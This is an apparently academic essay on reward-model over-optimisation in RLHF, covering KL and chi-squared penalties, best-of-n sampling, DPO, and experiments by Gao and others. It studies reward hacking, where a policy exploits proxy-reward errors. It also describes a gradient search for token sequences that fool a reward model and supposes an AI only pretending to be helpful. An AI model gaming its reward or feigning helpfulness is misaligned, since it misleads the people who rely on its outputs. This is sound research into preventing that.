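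Samples of this size say little about events rarer than about one in 10,000. The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring token sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding inputs that fool a model. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's responses, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. If a model used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, then

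KL divergence ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35

gain in expected reward ≈ 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) = 0.026

(The printed formulas contain two sign errors, but the results are correct.) This is very little reward for so much divergence. Keeping only the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses would produce the same divergence and, as Kwa and colleagues note, far more reward. They found nothing like the low-divergence exploits of the first theorem, although they could search only a tiny fraction of all sequences.

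Despite this result, the sequence can still be harmful when β is small. The tilted distribution multiplies its weight relative to an average-scoring response by exp(2.57/β). Below β ≈ 0.002, this factor more than offsets the sequence's log probability of −1,340, so the sequence gets more weight than all average-scoring responses combined. Ordinary high-scoring responses also gain weight and may still dominate. But researchers have described a β of 0.001 as common, so light tails alone do not rule out such exploits at the optimum.

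### How much depends on independence

The example with A to D has a single bounded error, yet its true utility collapses. The favourable theorem does not apply because the error is not independent of quality, as the only overrated response, D, is bad. If good responses were just as likely to be overrated by two points, selecting for the error would not change the mix of good and bad responses.

Kwa and colleagues think that independence probably fails for real reward models. The open reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had observed over-optimisation. Dependence would reconcile the two findings, for instance if optimising for errors brings out features of a response that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues also mention other explanations, such as OpenAI's reward models having heavier tails than the open ones.

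Over-optimisation can still occur when the errors average zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample with normally distributed utility, in which middling responses, those with utility between −1 and 1, have normally distributed errors and all others have none. Nearly every extremely high score then belongs to a middling response. As the score threshold rises, the expected utility of the middling responses that pass it approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the better ones need smaller errors to pass. The paper's conclusion still holds, since expected utility no longer grows without limit.

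Uneven noise can also make the tilted distribution worse than the base model. Suppose responses of quality v have normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v). Averaging over the errors, the tilt multiplies the weight of these responses by

exp(v/β + σ(v)²/(2β²))

The second term grows faster as β falls, so the target eventually favours the noisiest responses. In one example, good responses have a utility of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, while bad responses have a utility of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. The odds of a good response are highest at β = 1.25, where they are about 1.5 times the base model's, and they are lower than the base model's when β is below 0.625. This happens even though no response is systematically overrated and all the errors are light-tailed.

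Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for selection by score. With normal errors, the highest scores go to responses at the quality level where scores are noisiest, so choosing the top-scoring response can be worse than choosing at random. They also looked for such failures in public data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all on a set of programming problems, and one involved Starling-7B, so the highest scores from a reward model can be misleading on a particular kind of task even if its scores look normal overall. The data had only 32 responses per prompt, so an overrated response that the base model gives once in a thousand times would be missing for about 97% of prompts.

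## Over-optimisation in experiments, and the proposed remedies

Over-optimisation is hard to measure because nobody observes true utility directly. In 2022, Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

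### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d = √KL(π‖π0), the gain in gold score over the base model followed

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and reaches zero at 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The second formula can't hold for very small d, where its slope is infinite, as the researchers note.

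"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, a KL of about 6, and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000, a KL of about 10. Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. In reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted proxies of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as proxy size increased. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

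Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to reach the peak and to fall from it. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. When plotted against proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy score would make the gold score rise steadily with it, so they can't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to proxies failing on responses unlike their training data. The gold model can also differ from what people want, and the experiment doesn't capture any over-optimisation this causes.

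### The KL penalty and early stopping

Most of these reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one at various strengths, the proxy score at a given KL rose, but the gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier on the same curve, so they compare its effect to early stopping.

The theory predicts the higher proxy score, because tilted distributions achieve the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence. But if the extra reward comes from the proxy's errors, true utility may not rise.

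*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, that a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The experiment supports this only in a weak sense, because the penalty limited the damage by limiting how far the model moved, and stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL worked as well. The Bayesian derivation explains why a penalised objective has a particular optimum, but it assumes the reward is correct evidence, so it gives no reason to expect the penalty to protect against errors in the reward.

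The penalty is still useful in practice because it can let a run settle, whereas an unpenalised run continues past its peak in true quality unless someone stops it. But choosing β well requires the same information about true quality as choosing when to stop. Gao and colleagues measured only scores, so their experiment doesn't test whether the penalty preserves variety.

The finding comes from one set-up, and Gao and colleagues had seen evidence that it could be sensitive to hyperparameters. Even the "unpenalised" runs were somewhat restrained, because PPO limits how fast the model moves away from its own recent versions, which also slows its movement away from the base model. The researchers don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

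### Follow-ups on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. In their theoretical model, gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the gain is at most

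s·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is the familiar square-root formula for the tilt. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data carry no information about any other response, so the best anyone can do is to pick the best of those 2M. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this second limit by only 37%.

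The researchers drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and applied best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting to them. The peak gold score grew roughly as √log M (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), though for the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well. The tilting test is especially relevant here because it reweights the sampled responses directly, and so approximates the target without training error. The study therefore trained no language model by reinforcement learning.

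Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models for creative writing. Their proxies were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. Some proxies wrote out their reasoning first, while others answered immediately. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Reddit votes. They trained with online DPO, which repeatedly draws new pairs from the current model and has the proxy choose between them.

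Over-optimisation appeared here too. In one run with a reasoning proxy, the gold rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. Across eight matched settings, ratings fell from their peak by an average of 130 points with reasoning proxies and 60 with immediate-answer proxies. The reasoning proxies had been more accurate on a fixed test set of existing stories, yet the immediate-answer proxies gave the higher peak in seven of the eight settings, so test accuracy was a poor guide to which proxy would perform better in training. The ranking may depend on the gold model, though, since a different judge preferred the stories from the immediate-answer runs in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

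Weakening the penalty raised the peak gold rating in these experiments, from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the lowest value tested. This is compatible with over-optimisation at larger distances, because even the run with β = 0.002 had a KL of only about 0.9 at its peak. Checkpoints with high gold ratings could still produce repetitive stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint began with the same line.

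Neither study compared penalised and unpenalised reinforcement learning at equal KL. Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed KL records, so they declined to draw conclusions about the best gold rating at each KL. Results from newer models therefore support the rise and fall of the gold score, but the evidence comparing the penalty with early stopping still comes mainly from the 2022 experiment.

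### Direct preference methods

Models trained with DPO also over-optimise, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which use the same implicit reward but different loss functions. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses, while SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough. They ran each method with seven values of β and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries against human-written ones.

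For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse while KL kept growing. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, whereas the largest model did so little or not at all when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve, so the data can't be used to tell which formula is right.

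The accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs hardly predicted win rates among models of the same size. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation, so DPO models must be exploiting something besides people's preference for longer summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which does not determine a single model. As in the earlier case where labelers never see D, many models fit the comparisons equally well, including some that give most of their probability to responses outside the data.

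To test whether such solutions arise in practice, the researchers trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected sequence.

### Best-of-n sampling and bounded rewards

Best-of-n sampling avoids training altogether, and its target has an exact formula. Let F(r) be the fraction of the base model's responses that score at or below r, and assume there are no ties. As *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states, the chosen response has the distribution

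π_n(y) = π0(y)·n·F(r(y))^(n−1)

This is because any of the n draws can score highest, and the other n − 1 must then score lower. Since F^(n−1) = exp((n − 1)·log F), the result is a tilted distribution for the reward log F(r), with β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n sampling therefore exactly solves a penalised problem in which each score is replaced by the logarithm of its rank.

The KL from the base model follows by averaging log n + (n − 1)·log F over the chosen responses. The highest of n random ranks has an average logarithm of −1/n, so

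KL(π_n‖π0) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is in general an upper bound. The true value is lower when responses tie or when the base model repeats a response, as in the example with responses A to D. In the table, ties between B and C are broken at random.

| n | Upper bound on KL | Actual KL | Share of D | True utility |
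|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 4% | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 8% | 0.91 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.99 | 47% | 0.53 |
| 512 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 99% | 0.01 |

True utility rises and falls here too, but it peaks at 0.91, well above the 0.72 that tilting by the original scores can reach. This is because, by the formula for π_n, no response can become more than n times as common as it was, however high its score. Tilting depends on the size of D's mistaken lead over B and C, while best-of-n depends only on the fact that D ranks first.

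At the same KL as best-of-8, the tilted distribution has a higher proxy reward, 1.11 against 1.06, but its true utility is only 0.70. The example reproduces Gao and colleagues' result on a small scale, in that using KL more efficiently raises the proxy reward without improving true quality.

The best-of-n and tilted distributions can still be close. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formula for the divergence between them, which is 0.13 for best-of-8 and the tilt with β = 0.5. A developer who wants the tilted distribution can approximate it with soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n responses at random with weights exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that this method's divergence from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. However, soft best-of-n is sensitive to the size of the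 scores, as the tilted distribution is.

Limiting the rewards also reduces that sensitivity. If all scores lie within a range of width R, tilting can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(R/β). Capping the scores in the example at 1 gives D the same score as B and C, so as β approaches zero, D's share approaches only 2.5% and true utility approaches 0.975.

The cap works so well because it removes the distinction that the reward model gets wrong. With a cap of 1.5, D still has the largest share, 79% at β = 0.1. A developer therefore needs to know roughly the score above which the proxy becomes unreliable. A cap also removes any real differences in quality above it. Even with a cap, a small enough β makes e^(R/β) enormous for any fixed range.

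### Chi-squared regularisation

Another remedy keeps the scores and changes the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation and propose one based on the χ² divergence. With w(y) = π(y)/π0(y), this divergence can be written as

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π0(y)·(w(y) − 1)²

The χ² divergence has an advantage over the KL when a very rare response becomes less rare. Raising a small probability q to a larger one p adds about p·log(p/q) to the KL but about p²/q to the χ² divergence. In the earlier heavy-tailed case, responses that the base model gives once in 10¹² attempts appeared once in 1,000 after the change, which corresponds to a KL of 0.02 and a χ² divergence of about a million.

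**The optimum.** Suppose the objective is E_π[r] − (β/2)·χ²(π‖π0). At the optimum, the derivative r(y) − β·(w(y) − 1) must be the same for every response that keeps some probability, which gives

π(y) = π0(y)·max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ has whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. An extra point of reward now adds 1/β to a response's weight, whereas under the KL penalty it multiplies the weight by e^(1/β). Responses with equal rewards keep the base model's proportions under both penalties. The table compares the χ² optimum with two other methods in the example, with β and n chosen so that all three have an expected proxy reward of 1.06.

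| | A | B and C | D | True utility | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.44 | 11% | 71% | 17% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 3.4 |
| Best of 8 | 2% | 91% | 8% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.27 | 0% | 94% | 6% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.6 |

At the same proxy reward, the χ² penalty gives the best true utility even though its policy has the largest KL. The policy gains reward by replacing the unhelpful A with common good answers, because making the rare D more common incurs a large penalty. But the penalty would be just as large if D were an excellent answer that the base model rarely gave. With β below 0.01, the χ² optimum also answers D every time.

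**From DPO to χPO.** DPO reads a reward from the ratio w, which requires the optimum to give every response some probability. The χ² optimum can eliminate responses, so Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties. For E_π[r] − β·KL − (β/2)·χ², the same calculation gives

w(y) + log w(y) = (r(y) − λ)/β

χPO replaces log w in the DPO loss with w + log w, where w is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The logarithm dominates when w is small, which keeps every response possible, and the linear term dominates when w is large. Making one response 100 times as common while another stays as it was takes a reward difference of 4.6β at DPO's optimum and about 104β at χPO's.

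**The guarantee.** The theory measures how well the base model's samples cover a given model π by

C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π0(y)] = 1 + χ²(π‖π0)

The χ² penalty therefore directly penalises poor coverage. In the example, C is 2.6 for a model that answers only B and C in their original proportions and 100 for one that always answers D. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to compete with any chosen model depends on that model's C. χPO should therefore do about as well as the best well-covered model, and never much worse than the base model. For methods without this property, this number can depend on the worst-covered model under consideration, even if that is not the chosen model.

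This guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve it for general preferences, such as cyclic ones. The guarantee also covers only errors caused by too little data. If labelers consistently prefer long, confident, wrong answers, more comparisons will reinforce the mistake, and the guarantee will apply to the labelers' reward rather than the true utility.

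### Penalties on visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrive at the χ² divergence by a different argument, which applies to a reward that is systematically wrong. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the base model's outputs, and they define reward hacking as ending up with a lower true reward than the base model. The mistaken scores in the example easily qualify as a reasonable proxy, with a correlation of 0.92, yet the tilted target has a lower true reward than the base model when β is below about 0.24.

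A short argument shows how the correlation, c, leads to a guarantee. Let s_r and s_v be the standard deviations of the proxy reward and the true utility under the base model. The part of the proxy that true utility can't predict linearly has a standard deviation of s_r·√(1 − c²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π0 to π can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Subtracting the most that the unpredictable part could contribute gives

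gain in v ≥ (s_v/(c·s_r))·(gain in r − s_r·√(1 − c²)·√χ²(π‖π0))

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports the factor s_r·√(1 − c²) as the penalty strength for Laidlaw and colleagues' method. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. For the χ² optimum in the table above, the formula guarantees a gain in true utility of at least 0.41, and the actual gain is 0.55. For a model that always answers D, it limits the loss to 0.40, and the actual loss is 0.39. The heavy-tailed cases in the previous section rule out a similar guarantee for the KL based only on correlation and variance. The method is difficult to apply in practice because c depends on the true utility, which is unobserved.

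Laidlaw and colleagues also base the penalty on occupancy measures instead of action distributions. For an agent that acts over many steps, the occupancy measure is the distribution of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. A penalty on actions alone can stay small even when outcomes change a lot. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 decisions per trip, and its base model turns left at the first junction 1% of the time. A new model always turns left there and otherwise chooses the same actions as the base model would. The action distributions differ only at that junction, where the KL is log 100 = 4.6, so the average over all decisions is 0.046. Yet almost the whole trip now takes place in an area that the base model rarely visits.

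This distinction disappears for a language model that answers a single prompt if the whole response counts as one action. The visited states and actions are then the prompts and responses, so the only remaining difference is the use of χ² instead of KL. Penalties on visited states matter more when a model uses tools or browses websites, because its actions change its later inputs.

Because nobody can list all the states, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new model's behaviour from the base model's and used it to estimate the divergence. They tested the method on simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and on RLHF. Occupancy penalties gave higher true reward than action penalties in every environment. The χ² version was less sensitive to the penalty strength than the KL version and often reached higher true reward.

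### Correcting the reward before optimising

All these remedies accept the proxy's errors and limit their effect. A developer can also collect new labels and correct the proxy. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of doing this repeatedly by assuming that each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k and follows the same fitted curve. Adding up the rounds gives a gold gain of

d·(a − b·log d + b·log k)

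so retraining raises the final score by b·d·log k. The researchers caution that this can't continue for arbitrarily large k, and they had not tested it.

Repeated rounds of labelling are expensive, so Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs to label if there is only one round. Their "envelope" distribution weights each output by the highest probability it could have in the tilted target under any plausible corrected reward. An output that optimisation might make common therefore gets a high weight, even if the base model almost never produces it.

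In a simplified case, 100 different bad outputs share a total base probability of 1%, and labelling an output corrects only that output's score. If the penalty is weak enough to expose the errors, there is a 95% probability that bad outputs still make up at least a tenth of the target after 7,000 labels on the base model's samples. About 1,500 labels on samples from the envelope are enough to find and correct all 100 bad outputs with the same probability. If the bad outputs have a total base probability of one in a million, the 7,000 labels become 70 million, while the 1,500 stay the same. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, which should narrow the gap. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, labels on samples from the envelope reduced reward hacking, whereas labels on the base model's samples left it in place.

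### Does distribution matching reduce reward hacking?

None of these experiments compares distribution-matching training with reward maximisation as a defence against over-optimisation. A direct test would train one model with a KL-penalised reward and another by, say, minimising the forward KL to the same tilted distribution. It would then compare their true utility, measured independently of the proxy, at equal proxy reward or equal KL. No published study appears to have run a test of this kind on language models.

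The closest result is in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), whose method, RePULSe, produced fewer bad outputs than a reinforcement-learning baseline at a similar average return. This is useful evidence about rare failures, but the experiment does not check the return against a separate gold standard. For image generators, *iADD* (2026) compares the diversity of different methods at the same reward, but more varied images with the same proxy score could be better, equally good or flawed in more varied ways. As evidence about reward hacking, the gains in diversity and accuracy described in earlier sections have the same limitation.

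If both methods reach their target, they produce the same model, so there is no theoretical reason to expect either to perform better. Any difference would have to come from training that ends before reaching the target, and it could favour either method.

The example shows how matching might even do worse. Suppose each response has its own raw score, β = 0.25, and training starts from the base model with exact gradients. With a step size of 1, one step on the forward KL raises D's raw score by 0.57 and B's by only 0.015, because each score moves by the difference between its target probability and its current one. A step on the reverse KL raises D's score by 0.06 and B's by 0.61, because its gradient also weights each response by its current probability. Early in training, the forward KL would therefore raise the score of D, the overrated response, much more than the reverse KL would. A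 real network shares its parameters across responses and learns from noisy samples that might not include D, so only an experiment could show which effect matters more.

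## Whether closeness to the base model is a goal or a means

A fine-tuned model might stay close to the base model for its own sake, or only because closeness helps with something else, such as variety or protection against a faulty reward. Korbak and colleagues make the base model part of the goal. Their main argument, which they call a "double dissociation" (a term from neuropsychology), has two premises and a conclusion:

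1. Reward maximisation without divergence minimisation produces degenerate models.
2. Divergence minimisation without reward maximisation works well.
3. Divergence minimisation therefore explains the success of RLHF, and reward maximisation does not.

They accept that RLHF is formally reinforcement learning, since its objective is the expected value of a net score. But they object that this description gives no reason for choosing that particular score.

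"Divergence minimisation" has two meanings in this argument. Premise 1 is about leaving out the penalty for moving away from the base model, while premise 2 is about reducing the divergence from a target, which need not include the base model. If the target is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the overrated response D in the example with responses A to D makes up 53% of it at β = 1, compared with 4% of the tilted distribution. The problem is much worse for real text. If one string of tokens in 10⁸⁰ reads as normal English, the reward for normal English must be about 184 points higher than for other strings for it to make up half of the target at β = 1. Minimising a divergence is therefore not enough, and the argument at most supports including the base model in the target.

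### Does reward maximisation need an explicit penalty?

Premise 1 is true of the optimum, where plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. It also fits the GPT-2 experiments in which the model ended up repeating "Paris" endlessly. But many later runs without a KL penalty have gone better. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows one in which GRPO trained OLMo-2-7B with verifiable rewards and β = 0, starting directly from the pretrained model. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. The lecture describes these curves as healthy.

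Neither curve measures variety, and theorem-proving experiments by Kruszewski's team suggest that unpenalised training can reduce it. Still, a model that solves more problems without producing nonsense is a poor example of degeneration.

Such runs may have a penalty in all but name. PPO and similar algorithms limit how far each update moves the model, and every real run stops at some point. Suppose each update maximises expected reward minus b times the KL from the current model. By the tilt formula, it multiplies each probability by exp(r(y)/b) and rescales. After k updates,

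πₖ(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(k·r(y)/b)

This is the tilted distribution with β = b/k. With b = 10, the model reaches the target for β = 1 after 10 updates and the target for β = 0.25 after 40. By then, D has grown from 4% to 58% of responses. A run without a penalty can pass through the targets for progressively weaker penalties, and stopping early selects one of them. Real updates follow this path only roughly, because plain policy gradients also raise B's probability relative to C's. But the calculation fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted much like early stopping. It also suggests that, when training moves the model only a little, almost any method that raises the reward while controlling how much the model changes could work.

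A defender of premise 1 can reply that small updates and early stopping are ways of updating a prior, so these runs count as divergence minimisation. The formula supports this reply, but the reply makes the premise hard to test. If every run that stays near the base model counts as divergence minimisation, the only examples of pure reward maximisation left are runs that moved too far from it, and nobody disputes that moving too far is harmful.

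Developers have also set the penalty in ways that don't fit the Bayesian reading well. The RLHF Book describes the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to hold the KL near a chosen value:

new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e), where e = (KL − target KL)/target KL, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

If the KL is too high, the controller raises β, which pulls the model back toward the base model. Each adjustment changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least about 35 adjustments. In Bayesian inference, the strength of the evidence determines how far the posterior moves from the prior. The controller instead sets the distance in advance, as a budget for change, and adjusts the strength of the evidence to fit. If every score in the example doubled, a fixed β would give a more extreme target, but the controller would eventually double β and return to the old target.

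### Does divergence minimisation work without reward maximisation?

Korbak and colleagues support premise 2 by citing supervised fine-tuning and GDC, the forward-KL method of Khalifa and colleagues. They describe GDC's results as comparable with those of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. That is fair for the GPT-2 tasks, although GDC missed many of its targets. The 7-billion-parameter theorem prover is better evidence, because training with α-divergences gave it both high accuracy and good coverage over repeated attempts.

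GDC still trains on weighted samples from the model, much as reinforcement learning does, and differs only in its objective. Supervised fine-tuning does work without a reward, but it needs examples of the desired output, so its success doesn't show that a developer with only comparisons or an automatic checker could manage without a reward.

Another problem with the inference is that, in RLHF, the penalised reward and the reverse KL to the tilted distribution differ only by a constant and a factor of −β. No experiment can change one while holding the other fixed, so neither can explain RLHF's success better than the other. The comparison with neighbouring methods supports a weaker conclusion, that fine-tuning benefits from keeping information in the base model that the reward lacks, and that maximising an expected reward is only one way to keep it.

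### Should the best answer be random?

The opposing argument is that an expected reward can't exceed the highest reward, so choosing at random among several responses is never better than always giving the best one. For someone who wants the shortest path through a maze, choosing at random among the ten shortest paths only makes the average path longer. If people do value variety, the reward should include it, and then maximising the reward will produce variety.

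When a user draws several samples, randomness in the model's answers helps only if the attempts can't be coordinated. Suppose exactly one of two answers, X and Y, is correct, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the user draws two answers and can recognise the correct one. A model that always answers X succeeds 60% of the time. If the two draws are independent, the best model answers X 60% of the time and succeeds 76% of the time. But a model that can see its first attempt should answer X and then Y, which always succeeds. Rewarding the model for solving the problem after earlier attempts have failed would lead to this better strategy, in which the base model's proportions have no special role.

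Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that for translation or summarisation one may care only about the single best output, but they see two benefits in keeping a whole distribution. First, it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and larger models are often well calibrated, meaning that answers they give with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. Second, the most probable output is often poor, and methods that use many samples can improve on it. For example, minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the translation that agrees best with the other samples, and self-consistency takes the most common final answer from several chains of reasoning.

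These benefits are real, but both methods use variety to choose a single answer. Fine-tuning may also make the uncertainty estimates inaccurate. Suppose the base model answers X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, matching their chances of being correct, and the reward model scores X one point higher for its style. At β = 0.25, the tilted distribution gives X a probability of 98.8%, although X still has only a 60% chance of being correct. To preserve calibration, the reward must measure evidence of correctness on the right scale.

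### Protection against a faulty reward

If variety belongs in the reward, the penalty mainly serves to keep the model exploring and to limit how fast it changes, so that the reward model can be retrained often enough to stay accurate. The penalty could then just as well measure the distance from the last model for which the reward was reliable as the distance from the original base model.

The choice of reference matters because moving it to a newly trained model can carry forward part of an earlier scoring mistake. Suppose a first round of training reaches the tilted distribution at β = 1 with the mistaken score for D, and the developers then lower that score to 0. If they run a second round at β = 1, with the penalty measured from the first round's model, D ends at 2.1%. If they instead return to the base model and use the corrected scores at β = 0.5, D ends at 0.3%. True utility is similar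 in the two cases, at 0.81 and 0.83 respectively.

There is also a case for trusting the base model more. Human writing contains much of what people know and value, so adjusting a model of it may be easier than specifying good behaviour from scratch. The reward model then only has to be accurate on text that resembles the base model's. In Bayesian terms, the base model is a prior, and a Bayesian would not discard it because of one unreliable source of evidence, the reward model.

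How much closeness to the base model matters depends on whether feedback can eventually be trusted on difficult questions, such as whether a long technical argument is true. If it can, a better reward would gradually make the penalty for moving away from the base model unnecessary. If people will always mistake some persuasive falsehoods for truth, training a model more effectively to satisfy their judgements will produce more of these falsehoods. Staying close to the base model would then remain important, but still as a means of avoiding over-optimisation.

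### Fine-tuning as conditioning

When the aim is to predict, closeness to the base model is part of the goal. Conditioning a distribution on an event means keeping only the cases where the event occurs and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. A prompt conditions a language model on the beginning of a text. A binary filter conditions it on a property of the whole response, and the tilted distribution is a softer version of this.

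Some alignment proposals treat a pretrained model as a predictor of text and use fine-tuning to select one of its conditional distributions, such as the distribution of text given that a careful expert is writing. A fine-tuned model that no longer matches a suitable conditional distribution may score well, but it no longer predicts what such an expert would write. The KL penalty helps because the model that maximises reward minus the penalty is the base model conditioned on the evidence that the reward represents.

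Being a conditional of the base model guarantees little, since even a model that always answers D is the base model conditioned on the answer being D. But the KL divergence from the base model is larger for rarer conditions, as it is for binary filters, so a model with a small KL can't be the result of conditioning on something extremely rare.

A second difficulty is that many conditions can explain the same high reward. Training for helpfulness might select text by a helpful AI, text by an AI pretending to be helpful, or text that just happens to be helpful. To see what the penalty does, suppose the base model's responses to the training prompts come from three kinds of author. Genuinely helpful authors and pretenders write identical answers, which get a reward of 1, while indifferent authors write answers that get a reward of 0.

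| Author | Base model | Tilt with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 10% | 79% |
| Pretending | 1% | 8% |
| Indifferent | 89% | 13% |

The odds of a helpful author over a pretender are 10 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, at every positive β. Both receive the same reward, so the base model determines the odds. Without a penalty, the objective doesn't fix these odds, and an accident of training could change them. This is an argument for the penalty, but it depends on the base model's odds being favourable, because the penalty would also preserve odds that favoured pretenders.

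This picture is simplified, since real networks may not represent text as a mixture of authors. The difference between the authors matters only on new prompts where they would behave differently, and the tilted distribution on the training prompts does not determine what the network does on those new prompts.

### Agents and chance events

The discussion so far treats a response as a single action whose outcome the model controls completely. But an agent may search the web, run a program or place an order, and the result can depend on chance. Korbak and colleagues mention frameworks such as active inference, which describe an agent by the distribution of behaviour it should produce. Applying their Bayesian formula directly to an agent whose results depend on chance can go wrong, because the formula changes the probabilities of chance events as well as those of actions.

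Suppose an agent can take a safe option with a reward of 1 or bet on a fair coin, for a reward of 2 on heads and −1 on tails. The base model chooses each option half the time, and β = 0.5. The bet has an average reward of 0.5, so it is worse than the safe option. The posterior over whole sequences of actions and events, called trajectories, gives each action a a total weight of

π0(a)·E[exp(r/β) | a]

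The average of exp(r/β) is 7.4 for the safe option and 27.4 for the bet, so the agent bets in 79% of the trajectories. When it does, the coin lands heads 99.8% of the time. But an agent can only choose whether to bet, and the coin stays fair. The policy with the highest penalised reward uses the weights

π0(a)·exp(E[r | a]/β)

which are proportional to 7.4 and 2.7, so it bets only 27% of the time.

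| | Chance of betting | Expected reward with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0.75 |
| Best penalised policy | 27% | 0.87 |
| Policy that copies the posterior's choices | 79% | 0.61 |

Copying the posterior's choices produces a worse agent than the base model, because the posterior assumes good luck.

The identity between penalised reward and reverse KL still holds here, but no policy can reach the target, and even the best one has a reverse KL of 1.24 from it. Minimising the reverse KL over the available policies gives the sensible 27%, but minimising the forward KL gives 79% because the resulting policy matches the posterior's choices. Premise 2 of the double dissociation therefore fails for this agent if "divergence minimisation" means minimising the forward KL to the posterior over trajectories. The problem does not arise in ordinary text generation, which involves no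 outside chance events.

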